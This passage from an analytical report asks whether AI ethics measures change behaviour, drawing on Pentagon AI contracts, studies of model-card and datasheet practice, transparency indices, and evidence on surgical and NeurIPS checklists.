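In April 2026, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse such work. The contract states that the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight and control. A company spokesperson expressed the same view when the deal became public, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

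Legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that Google would have to adjust or remove safety features that prevented a lawful use. Google also can't see what the military asks its models to do, because the classified networks have no outside connection.

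The 2018 principles might not have prevented this contract. Causing injury is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, and the principles listed supplying general-purpose tools as a factor to weigh, not as something to avoid. But Google had also promised to evaluate the likely uses of its technology and to limit harmful ones, and it would have struggled to explain how it could do that on a network it can't see. Employees would at least have had a published commitment to quote.

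Google's employees also had less power than in 2018. About 4,000 people signed the Maven petition, while the 2026 letter had around 1,000 signatures by early May. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had organised through. An anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that many colleagues did not know about the contract. Google could also argue that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and that refusing them carried legal and business risks.

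Public pressure had more effect on OpenAI. The company had said it supported limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, then signed a Pentagon contract for all lawful uses. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, employees objected, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought the published portion of OpenAI's contract contained some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google's does not. He warned that other clauses might undermine that guarantee.

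Anthropic had written its limits into the contract. According to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, the company refused to remove them. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic was contesting the label in court when Nolan wrote in May 2026.

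This is the clearest case in which an AI company's written limits affected who could use its product. It doesn't prove that the wording caused the refusal, because leaders who care enough to put such limits in a contract might have refused without them. But because of the wording, the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to delete the clauses, and Anthropic's leaders had to answer. If the contract had only said "should not", the Pentagon could have used the models as it liked and argued later about what that meant.

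## Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Model cards, datasheets and system cards describe something developers have already built, whereas a pledge states what a company will or won't do. Having to list a model's failures could lead developers to look for them and change the product, and customers who learn of the failures may pick a different model. Most published cards, however, contain little about failures. Two small experiments suggest that a good datasheet or a well-placed prompt may make engineers more likely to raise an ethical problem, but neither followed a model through to release.

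### What goes into a card

The original proposal for model cards, from 2019, has nine sections, which Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) set out in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*:

- **Model details:** the version, type, date and licence, and whom to contact
- **Intended use:** the tasks and users the model is for, and similar uses it is not for
- **Factors:** the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect how well it works
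- **Metrics:** how the developers measured its performance
- **Evaluation data:** what they tested it on, and why they chose that data
- **Training data:** what it learned from, or at least how that data divides between groups
- **Quantitative analyses:** test results for each factor, separately and in combination
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, foreseeable risks and what the developers did about them
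- **Caveats and recommendations:** any other concerns

A datasheet contains similar questions about a dataset. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists seven areas that the questions cover: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. According to the textbook, creating a datasheet is meant partly to help its writer anticipate ethical problems and partly to help other people choose suitable data.

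The fields in a model card vary in how much work they take. A developer can write down a model's date from memory, but to complete the quantitative analyses for a face recognition program, she has to test it separately on groups such as older women. She may discover that it works badly for them while there is still time to fix it.

Suppose the weather company uses its location log to train a model that predicts where crowds will form. The engineer who writes a datasheet for the log has to explain how the company collected the positions and whether users agreed. If she can't defend the answers, she may argue for deleting the log. A bus company that wants to plan routes with the model could learn from the model card that the data covers only smartphone owners who opened a weather app, and collect its own data instead. Both outcomes depend on someone including unflattering details in the documents.

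### What developers write down

The largest count of model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 model repositories on the site on 1 October 2022 and found cards in 32,111 of them. They give the share as 44.2 per cent, though their counts work out at 42.8 per cent. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of all downloads.

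The researchers then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers most often described how they trained the model, which they already knew and which reflects well on them. Fewer than one card in five had a section on limitations, and even among the 100 most popular models, most cards lacked one. When developers did report test results, they usually gave one average for the whole test set, which can hide poor results for a particular group. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling.

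The environmental sections show that a section can be complete without anyone having thought about it. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 contained text that matched the template of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two programs that build a model and write part of its card. Liang and colleagues welcome this because it can make developers aware of their models' carbon emissions, but a developer can publish the figure without reading it. Automation suits facts that software can measure. A program that filled in the ethical considerations automatically would remove the main reason for having that section, which is to make developers think about them.

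A limitations section can also exist mainly to protect its author. About 89 per cent of the limitations sections for the 100 most popular models included a disclaimer, such as a warning against using the model in production. Such a disclaimer may deter a careless user, but it doesn't explain what would go wrong.

Researchers who read cards by hand found even less about ethics. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, sampled 378 Hugging Face model cards from July 2022. Only one card (0.3 per cent) had a section on ethical considerations. Many "Intended Use" and "Training Data" sections were empty. One model on the site imitated the tweets of Mike Pence, the former American vice president, and its developers had published no ethical considerations or caveats.

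Datasets had poorer documentation than models. Only 28.5 per cent of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face had a card. The site supplies a standard set of headings for dataset cards, so all 321 cards in the sample had the main sections, but only 9 per cent of the material under "Considerations for Using the Data" had any content. The template had little effect on whether anyone wrote anything under that heading.

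Bhat and colleagues checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions. The documents were 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub and 28 from companies, plus 30 GitHub documents whose authors did not call them model cards. About 35 per cent of all the documents discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10 per cent described how the developers had dealt with an ethical issue, and fewer than 10 per cent gave measurements to support the discussion.

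The cards on Hugging Face covered about as much of the model card format as the GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards. Hugging Face labels a model's description file as its model card whatever the file contains, and evidently few developers wrote a different kind of description because of the label. Companies and GitHub developers who had chosen the format covered more of it, but they may already have cared more about documentation.

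Bhat and colleagues scored only whether information was present, and the quality of that information varied widely. One company's only sentence on ethics was that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. By contrast, Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a program that detects people, bags and faces in images, has information that someone planning to install cameras in a car park could use. Nvidia warns that the program may fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20 per cent hidden, and in dim light.

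*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90 per cent, against 15.4 per cent in the earlier count by Liang and colleagues. The difference can't show how much documentation improved in three years, because Mamirov and colleagues selected cards to span different kinds of model, whereas Liang and colleagues counted every card on the site, including those of models that hardly anyone used. The two teams also defined the sections differently. About 65 per cent of the 100 cards covered safety evaluation and about 60 per cent covered bias, though often superficially. In both studies, developers covered technical details more often than risks.

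Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the 100 cards. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A customer who wants to compare the warnings on five models may have to read all five cards in full, so the warnings are less likely to affect the choice.

### Do cards change which models people use?

The 43 per cent of models that have cards account for 90.5 per cent of downloads, so the average model with a card has about 13 times as many downloads as the average model without one. Cards may cause part of this gap, but developers of popular models also have more reason to write a card, and often more staff to write it. To separate the card's effect from the model's popularity, researchers would have to add cards to models that lack them.

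In November 2022, Liang and colleagues added new model cards to 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote the cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The team compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. They also tracked 92 similar models that did not get new cards.

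Their method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in downloads in the comparison group from the change in the group with new cards. If general interest in AI rose that month, it should have raised downloads in both groups, and the subtraction removes that effect. The researchers also divided each model's weekly downloads by that model's earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the results.

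They uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart, and the results disagree:

| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (week of 7 November) | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second (week of 14 November) | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

For the first batch, downloads of the comparison models rose by 2.4 per cent, so the new cards had no visible effect. For the second, downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = .01). Averaged over all 42 models, the increase would be about 12 per cent, but almost nine-tenths of that comes from the 16 models in the second batch.

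Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, since people download fewer models when they are away from work. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison group is meant to remove holiday effects. It seems at least as likely that a few of the 16 models became more popular for unrelated reasons. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

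Even an increase of 29 per cent would explain very little of the thirteenfold gap between models with and without cards.

Downloads also don't show whether a card makes anyone behave better. The experiment left the models themselves unchanged. A person may download a model because the card explains how to install it, then use it for a purpose the card warns against. An effective warning may even reduce downloads. If the bus company read about the smartphone data and chose a different model, that would count as a failure in this experiment, although the warning would have worked. To measure conduct, researchers would have to find out what people did with the models, for instance by checking how many used them for purposes the cards rule out.

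The experiment has no bearing on whether writing a card changes a developer's mind, because the models' developers did not write these cards.

### Engineers with a datasheet

Boyd's 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, includes an experiment that came closer to the moment when an engineer decides what to build. She published the experiment separately in 2021. The 23 participants worked with or were studying machine learning, and had an average of three and a half years' experience. Each received the same assignment from a fictional national jewellery chain, which wanted a program that would detect faces on its security cameras and later recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour.

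Boyd supplied 171 deliberately unrepresentative photographs as a sample of the training data. About 71 per cent showed men and 89 per cent showed people who appeared white. A program trained on such data may misidentify women and people with darker skin more often, and in this case a mistake could lead a shop to call the police on an innocent customer. The photographs also raised a privacy problem, since the people in them might not have agreed to their use.

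Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, and the other 12 did not. All 23 spent about 25 minutes exploring the material and planning what to do, thinking aloud as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, moving gradually towards ethics, and finally asked directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without a datasheet (12) |
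|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Engineers with the datasheet were about twice as likely to raise an issue unprompted as those without it (64 per cent against 33 per cent). This is only weak evidence that the datasheet helped, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 22 per cent of the time if the datasheet had no effect. With groups this small, researchers can reliably detect only differences of nearly 60 percentage points or more.

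The engineers' comments as they worked add some support. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet without encouragement, and four raised their first ethical issue while reading it. One engineer in this group had been dismissing most of the document as irrelevant before reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." The one engineer who never opened the datasheet was also the only participant who never mentioned an ethical issue.

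All 12 engineers without a datasheet eventually named an issue, most of them only in the interview. They evidently knew enough to see the problem, or could work it out once asked. Boyd suggests they may have thought ethics was outside the task. If so, the datasheet helped both by supplying facts and by making ethics seem relevant, and a plain question at a design review might achieve much the same. Boyd would ask it at irregular intervals, because people who see the same question on every form may learn to answer "no" out of habit.

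The timing may have reduced the difference between the groups. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing.

The datasheet was unusually good. Boyd, who wrote it, stated that the photographs over-represented white men and that the people in them might not have consented. Someone promoting a dataset has less reason to be so frank. Most dataset cards on Hugging Face had nothing under the heading for such warnings. The experiment therefore tests how a candid datasheet, which engineers seldom get, can help a reader.

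The engineers who noticed problems also differed in what they would do about them. Four considered replacing the photographs with a different dataset, and all four had the datasheet. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project. Most wanted to change the mix of faces in the data, but they disagreed about the right mix. Some wanted equal numbers from each group, others wanted to match the shops' customers, and one considered matching the criminal population. Two considered artificially darkening photographs of white people, and one of them looked for a method. Several worried about privacy, but few had a plan to protect it.

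Boyd measured what the engineers noticed and proposed. They didn't train a model, so they had none to change or withhold. They also had no manager who had already promised the jeweller a working system.

### Prompts while an engineer is writing

Boyd's engineers read a document someone else had written. To study how people write one, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for JupyterLab, where many data scientists write and run their code. DocML displays the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each section when the user points at its title and links to good examples. When the user tries to export the card, it points out any empty sections. Bhat and colleagues hoped this would prompt engineers to think about ethics during development, while they can still change the model.

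Sixteen data scientists took part in the test of DocML, eight using it and eight working without it. All were told about model cards beforehand. They started from an existing project with a short, faulty card and completed two tasks of about 20 minutes each. In the first, they chose one of two models and improved its documentation. In the second, they built a new model from the same data using different features and updated the card.

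Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. All three noted ethically sensitive features in the data, such as race and ethnicity, and one also described how the model might affect two groups of people. But if three of the 16 would have written about ethics with or without DocML, all three would land in the same group by chance one time in five. One of the three also had a technical problem and could not use DocML until the end of the second task, so the prompts are unlikely to account for everything that person wrote.

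DocML's prompts did not make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues planted three contradictions between the card and the code. The group without DocML fixed ten of the 24 possible errors, and the group with it fixed nine. People with DocML found the relevant code more easily, and most said the tool's features were necessary. Those findings concern usability, and the study provides much less evidence about effectiveness.

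A prompt may matter more in ordinary work than it did in the study, where everyone, including the comparison group, had just learned about model cards. Six months later, an engineer might have forgotten them unless they appeared on her screen, or she might have learned to close the panel. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory study can't test this well and that they would have preferred to follow developers over a longer period.

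The DocML researchers compared the documents that participants produced, but did not assess whether the models became fairer or safer. Documenting that a model uses race exposes a problem, which is useful if a reviewer then asks the engineer to justify or remove that use. The study had no such reviewer and no release that could be delayed. In the bias experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, researchers inspected the programs that engineers wrote. A study of DocML could do the same by giving half of a large group the prompts, then testing everyone's models for differences between racial groups.

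### What the large AI companies disclose

Hugging Face hosts many models by students and hobbyists, who may lack the time to write a full card. The companies that build the largest models can't plead a shortage of staff. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores them on 100 indicators, covering matters such as their training data, the computing power they used, their safety tests and the effects of their products. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model.)

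*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on transparency. The average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. When they overlap, a model may do well on a test simply because it has seen the answers.

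The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The 2025 index replaced some indicators, made others stricter and added companies that scored poorly, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stricter marking alone also seems unlikely to explain the largest falls. Meta went from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

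The 2024 edition is the best evidence that outsiders can change what companies disclose. For the first edition, the researchers used information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports instead, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Every company scored in both editions released something new. But the effect depended on companies' willingness to take part, and in 2025 only 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent.

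Wan and colleagues found that all five members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, that they scored ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may insist on more information before they buy, or companies that sell to them may have fewer secrets worth keeping. If customer demand is the reason, then some customers do use the documentation, although informing them does not necessarily make models safer.

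A company's rank also depends heavily on what the scorers count. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80 per cent in the Atlas, whereas it scored 14 on the Stanford index. The Atlas allots 45 per cent of its marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 concentrates on such subjects. The Stanford index gives much more weight to how a company obtained its data, what resources it used and what happened after release. The graders also differed. In the Atlas, three AI language models searched for public documents and voted on whether each topic had detailed coverage, a passing mention or none.

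Even under the Atlas's scheme, safety reporting had large gaps. Each of the 50 models could earn up to 4 points out of 100 for reporting on deceptive behaviour, and together they lost 148 of the 200 points available. Like the scores for the White House commitments, this figure reflects what companies published, not what they tested.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models that anyone can download. None came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires before it calls a model open source. Outsiders can run and test these models, but they can't check what data they were trained on.

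### When the document is late or missing

A system card can affect a release only if the company does the work for it beforehand. If the company does that work a month later, it may still discover a danger, but by then millions of people may be using the model, and early customers will have chosen it without the warnings.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to for its Astra models, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI may have run the tests without publishing the results, but nobody outside the company can tell. Unlike the companies that ignored their White House commitments, OpenAI could face legal consequences if the watchdog is right about the law.

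The same company held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns later that month, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*. So AI companies do sometimes withhold a model, but a company can run a safety test and act on the result without writing a system card. Crediting the card with a delay like this one would require evidence that the company ran the test because it knew it would have to publish the result, or that an employee found the danger while writing the card.

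## Checklists and required statements

A checklist ties each step to a particular moment in the work, whereas a company can write a system card at any time, even after release. In surgery, this has probably prevented some complications, though perhaps fewer than the most famous study suggests. In machine learning research, code sharing rose sharply in the same year that a checklist was introduced, but other changes happened that year too. Researchers have helped product teams design fairness checklists without measuring whether the products became fairer.

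### What a checklist adds to a code

The ACM code requires members to avoid harm but leaves them to work out what that involves. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 specific items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points in an operation. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist check details such as the patient's allergies and consent. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes what might go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the count of needles and sponges.

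Because a checklist is used at a fixed moment and names a specific step, nobody has to remember the rule unprompted or interpret a word like "harm". It also requires somebody to answer, which gives a junior nurse a chance to interrupt a senior surgeon.

The weather company could write an item of this kind. Before each release, one engineer would record the app's network traffic and confirm that it contained no exact coordinates. She would not need to decide what "necessary" means, because the item's writer would already have decided. This is also the main limitation, because the item would not address a danger its writer had not foreseen.

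### Eight hospitals

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Toronto and London to Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist, which took between a week and a month, and another 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with any major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

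Better use of antibiotics explains part of the improvement. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients given antibiotics correctly rose from 30 to 96 per cent with the checklist, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Three of the eight hospitals had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. The checklist therefore led some hospitals to reorganise their work as well as reminding individuals what to do.

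Results from another hospital, in a rich country, are harder to explain. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and staff there already carried out all six for 94 per cent of patients. That figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. The hospital had not held formal team briefings before, so better communication may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held the new ones. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have caused the fall.

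The study had no comparison hospitals, so it could not rule out other reasons for the fall in complications. Each hospital had a local project leader, the support of its management and a full-time data collector. Before introducing the checklist, the researchers also told each hospital where its care was falling short, which could have improved care on its own. People may also work more carefully when they know that someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff could have known about the study either way.

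The mortality result is also based on fewer than 100 deaths in the two periods combined. At the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Ontario

Health services adopted the checklist quickly. Britain's began a national programme within weeks of the study's publication. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital introduced its checklist with three months afterwards, and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications.

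| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Patients who went home the same day (before the checklist) | 9.9% | 61.0% |
| Source of the data | Trained data collectors and surgical teams | Administrative health records |

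The Ontario study was large enough to detect a halving of deaths, so it rules out an effect of that size there, but not a smaller one. Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were 9 per cent lower with the checklist, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. If the fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real and due to the checklist, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months (0.06 per cent of 106,370), which would be well worth a few minutes of talking.

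Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Most of the Ontario patients had minor surgery, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent, which was not significant either. Administrative records may also miss complications, though they are unlikely to miss many deaths.

Critics of the study mostly argued that Ontario's surgical teams had not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but they were reporting on themselves. The Hospitalist put this objection in a headline, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. In a response published by Longwoods, people who had led the checklist's introduction in Canada criticised the study's methods and feared that the study would harm patients. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need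 a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that other critics complained that staff had received no formal training and that most hospitals had not adapted the list to their own work. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had run an educational or other special programme.

A rough calculation shows how much of Ontario's result poor use could explain. At one Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams completed it fully in only 39 per cent of operations. If Ontario's teams did the same, and if a completed checklist cuts deaths by 47 per cent, as in the eight hospitals, and an incomplete one does nothing, deaths would fall by 0.39 × 47, or about 18 per cent. That is just inside Ontario's confidence interval. But this calculation favours the checklist, because teams in the eight hospitals often skipped steps too, and the 47 per cent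 is already an average over good and bad use.

So the original estimate was probably too high as well. Urbach and colleagues point out that hospitals are more likely to publish a study of their checklist if their results improved. With thousands of hospitals using the list, many will improve by chance. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more.

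### A randomised trial in Norway

Urbach and colleagues also noted that no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues in Norway soon published a randomised trial, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. During most of the rollout, some specialties were using the checklist while others were not, so the researchers could adjust for general changes over time, which a before-and-after comparison can't do.

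Complications fell from 19.9 per cent of operations without the checklist to 11.5 per cent of those in which the team used all three parts. This comparison leaves out 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of the list. Leaving them out could make the checklist look more effective than it is, because teams may skip it in emergencies, when patients are already in danger. But when Haugen and colleagues included those operations, the reduction was still 7.5 percentage points, down from 8.4.

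Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could be due to chance. An important limitation is that the trial randomised only five specialties. Ward doctors and surgeons recorded the complications as part of their normal work. They knew that the checklist had been introduced, but not which outcomes the researchers would examine.

Scotland's experience suggests that a national programme can do better than Ontario's. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study by Ramsay and colleagues of hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014. Introducing the checklist was associated with a 36.6 per cent relative fall in deaths after surgery. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is unlikely to explain the fall. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme,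 and the study can't separate their effects.

The size of the effect remains uncertain even when studies are pooled. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) reviewed three meta-analyses, which found that deaths were roughly a quarter lower with the checklist. It rated confidence in all three as critically low because of flaws in the meta-analyses' methods, including how they combined results and checked for unpublished studies. Most of the underlying studies were also observational. The Norwegian trial is better evidence, and it supports a reduction in complications more firmly than a reduction in deaths.

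### Ticked boxes and completed steps

Møller and colleagues watched video of 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen hospital operating room fitted with cameras and microphones, and compared it with the hospital's records. Teams had completed 89 per cent of the checklist items according to the electronic records, which a nurse filled in, but 47 per cent according to the video.

| Item | Completed according to the records | Completed on video |
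|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity before the first cut | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon reviews what might go wrong | 91% | 69% |
| Team members introduce themselves | 96% | 7% |
| Discuss the risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |

At least six operations had a record of a final check that never took place. Teams typically spent about 40 seconds on eight items before the first cut.

The gap overstates how much care patients missed. Møller and colleagues marked an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff counted the sponges and instruments in every operation, for example, but often too early to qualify. Some teams also checked the anaesthetic machine without announcing it. Still, the purpose of many items is to get staff to say things aloud, since a silent check can't warn a colleague.

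Other hospitals have similar problems. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, another study of gynaecological surgery, found the form in 93 per cent of patients' charts, but only 22 per cent of the forms were complete. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian study of 212 filmed procedures on blood vessels, in which teams again reported doing more than they did. Teams with more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the checklist.

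Interviews help explain why staff tick boxes for steps they have skipped. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, including 17 in Ontario. An Ontario surgeon said nurses tended to mark the list complete because "otherwise the manager will say how come this case went ahead". Other interviewees described surgeons who refused to take part, colleagues who rolled their eyes, and hospitals that had announced the checklist by memo. An Ontario nurse said there were no consequences for not using it.

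These were volunteers from more than 900 people the researchers had invited, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. But their accounts fit the video evidence. They also show a weakness in Ontario's policy: the province made hospitals publish how often they used the checklist but didn't check how they used it. A nurse who reported an incomplete checklist could get herself and her colleagues into trouble, but she faced no penalty for falsely marking it complete.

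After the Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, deaths fell only among patients whose checklist the team had completed. Patients with no completed checklist had higher odds of dying than patients before the policy began. Skipping the checklist is unlikely to make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. As Urbach and colleagues suggest, the teams probably skipped it for patients who were already at greater risk, so the difference in deaths may not show that completing the checklist saves lives.

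### Sharing code at a research conference

Machine learning researchers often can't reproduce each other's results, partly because papers leave out details or come without code. In 2019 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asked authors to complete a reproducibility checklist when they submitted a paper. The questions included whether the paper described its algorithm clearly, how many times the authors had run each experiment and whether they had linked to their code.

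*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021), whose team included organisers of the programme, reports that fewer than half of the papers accepted in 2018 came with code, compared with nearly three-quarters in 2019. Most studies of ethics frameworks can't show a change like this in what people released.

But the checklist may not have caused it. That same year, the organisers announced that they expected accepted papers to come with code for new algorithms, though they did not require it. They also ran a challenge in which other researchers tried to reproduce accepted papers, so authors knew that someone might try to run their code. Norms in the field were changing too. ICML, another large machine learning conference, only encouraged authors to submit code that year, and about two-thirds of its accepted papers had some, so the NeurIPS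 checklist may have added little.

The organisers could have separated these influences by asking a random half of the authors to complete the checklist while applying the code policy to everyone. They would also have needed to test the code, because the program behind a link may not run, or may produce different results from those in the paper.

### Writing about the effects on society

In 2020 NeurIPS introduced a much less definite requirement, that every paper include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible good and bad consequences for society. Authors could state that the requirement did not apply to their work. Reviewers could judge a statement inadequate but were not supposed to let this affect the paper's score. They could separately flag serious ethical concerns.

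*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the statements that researchers were required to write. Researchers wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and some recommended ways to prevent harm. The statements varied in how specific they were, how certain their authors sounded and whether they focused on benefits or dangers. So the requirement got researchers to write about subjects that a technical paper would often leave out. The analysis covered only the text, so it can't show whether anyone changed an experiment or decided not to publish a model.

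For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the papers at the conference. They concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what a good statement contains.

A reviewer can test an answer about code by opening the link and trying to run the program. But if researchers write that the weather company's model for predicting crowds may help cities plan bus routes and might also help governments find protesters, the reviewer has nothing to check. Both predictions are plausible, and neither could be shown to be wrong before the conference. Researchers who write more theoretical papers have an even harder task, because they may have no idea who will use their work.

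A statement about society is easier to verify if it concerns something the authors have already done. The crowd researchers could report whether they tried to recover individual users' movements from the model, and how often they succeeded. A reviewer could assess that test like any other experiment. The test would not reveal every possible misuse, but it might lead the authors to remove some data before releasing the model.

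The two requirements differ in researchers' incentives as well as in verifiability. Sharing code can bring researchers citations and make their results more credible, whereas a frank account of possible harm may only make a paper less attractive. Researchers who shared code therefore had reasons to do so besides satisfying the reviewer. They might still answer an easily checked question about harm evasively if honesty put the paper at risk.

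In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist question about negative effects on society. This made it easy for reviewers to see whether authors had discussed the subject, but no easier to judge how well they had done so.

### Fairness checklists for product teams

Product teams can check whether a speech recognition program makes more errors for some accents than for others, but they also have to imagine whom a new product might harm. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) describe working on a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The items cover each stage of a product, from the first idea through building and launch to later updates, so that a team considers fairness while it can still change the design.

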